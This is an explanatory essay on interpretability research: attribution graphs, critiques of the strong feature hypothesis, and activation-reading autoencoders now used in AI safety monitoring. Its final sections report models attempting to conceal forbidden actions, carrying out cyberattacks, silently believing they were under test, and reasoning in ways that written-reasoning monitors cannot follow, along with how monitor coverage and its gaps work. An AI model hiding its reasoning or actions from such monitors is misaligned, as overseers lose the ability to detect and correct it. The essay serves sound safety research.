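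Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can show what information a token received from "Dallas", but not why the model attended to "Dallas" instead of another word. For some prompts this is the main thing to explain. Attention can also help with binding, by selecting the token that holds a particular combination of properties, so a graph may not explain the step that kept those properties together.

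Interventions are the best check on the part of the graph that researchers can read. Replacing Texas with California worked in the original model, with its own MLPs, so the result does not depend on the transcoder's accuracy. But the test covers only the path the researchers chose, and other paths may contribute to the same answer. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism.

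Circuits made of neurons, such as those of Arora and colleagues, avoid replacement error because they use parts of the original model. They still depend on the inputs chosen for the test. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that researchers turned to interpretability partly to anticipate the unexpected ways models behave in new situations. Average loss on ordinary text is a poor test of whether an explanation helps with this. If an explanation leaves out a behaviour that affects one token in 100,000, and this raises the loss on those tokens by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.00005.

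### The strong feature hypothesis

Better dictionaries might reduce the error terms, and some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would eventually describe a whole model. Lewis Smith of DeepMind, speaking only for himself, argued that this hope depends on what he called the strong feature hypothesis, that everything a network represents has its own direction and that each of these directions has a meaning people can recognise in isolation. He thinks the weaker claim that many features have directions is well supported.

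One of his objections concerns variables that matter only within a computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter does not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network had a direction for such a variable, a researcher would have to understand the procedure to recognise what the direction was for, and might find no pattern by looking only at the text that activated it.

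Smith also doubts that a direction has one meaning everywhere. He studied latents that helped small language models make a verb agree with its noun across a relative clause. In that circuit, the latents seemed to represent whether the noun was singular or plural. The examples that activated them most strongly across a large body of text suggested a more specific meaning, which was correct for those examples but didn't describe what the latents did in the circuit. Even an accurate label leaves much to explain. A latent labelled "Arabic" might respond only to letters of the alphabet, or it might also be sensitive to grammar.

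Smith's deepest objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can have knowledge that it does not explicitly represent. Smith's main example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. It may rate one move above another because it searched many continuations and found that the first move led to better positions. It ends up with a value for each move, but the reason for the difference may not be written down in any part of the program. The librarian network is a much simpler example, since it predicts that librarians own cats but has no "librarians own cats" unit.

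The best reply is that a transformer's architecture limits where its intermediate results can be. AlphaZero's search runs outside its neural network and can go on for many steps, while a language model has to produce each token in a fixed number of layers. Whatever one layer passes to the next has to be in the activations, where researchers can find and change it. Longer reasoning has to go through the tokens the model writes or the activations it stores for earlier tokens. An intermediate result may still lack its own direction or a simple label.

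Attribution graphs also answer part of the objection about isolated labels, because they describe a latent by its causes and effects. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, latents for "rabbit", a possible final word, were active before the model began the second line. When they suppressed these latents, the model ended the line with a different word. The latents served as a plan, which a list of the examples that activate them most strongly might not reveal. An internal variable can therefore have a readable direction, although "rabbit" is easier to recognise than a counter would be.

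This reply justifies looking for features, which Smith does not oppose. He has worked on SAEs and accepts that they may be useful for finding examples of worrying behaviour. But the reply does not justify the plan of listing every feature and checking that none is dangerous, because that plan fails if even one dangerous behaviour comes from many ordinary parts working together. Smith notes that a bacterium can pursue reproductive success effectively without representing it anywhere, and a model might likewise act as if it had a goal that no single direction represents.

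### From a full account to partial tools

In his December 2026 statement of the Anthropic team's new priorities, Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this translation, though the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

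The change is partly because newer models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting the steps into words, and cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Safety teams have relied on reading what models write, so they increasingly need a way to inspect the activations directly. The team also investigates cases in which models have misbehaved, such as cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to conceal forbidden actions. It is often important in these cases to know what the model represented when it acted.

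Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoders in a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. They checked these findings with other methods. In a separate test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and those with access to the autoencoders did better than those without.

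These descriptions raise the old question about labels. Training rewards the descriptions for helping to rebuild the activation vector, not explicitly for being true or readable, so a fluent sentence could include false details that help the reconstruction. Even a correct description may mention something that the model represents but does not use, which is why the auditors needed other evidence.

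A monitor of a model's activations can be useful even when no one can explain the whole model. Suppose reading the model's output misses 10% of harmful actions, and the monitor catches half of those. The share that goes undetected then falls from 10% to 5%. An alarm would give investigators a reason to look more closely, but a lack of alarms would not show that the model was safe.
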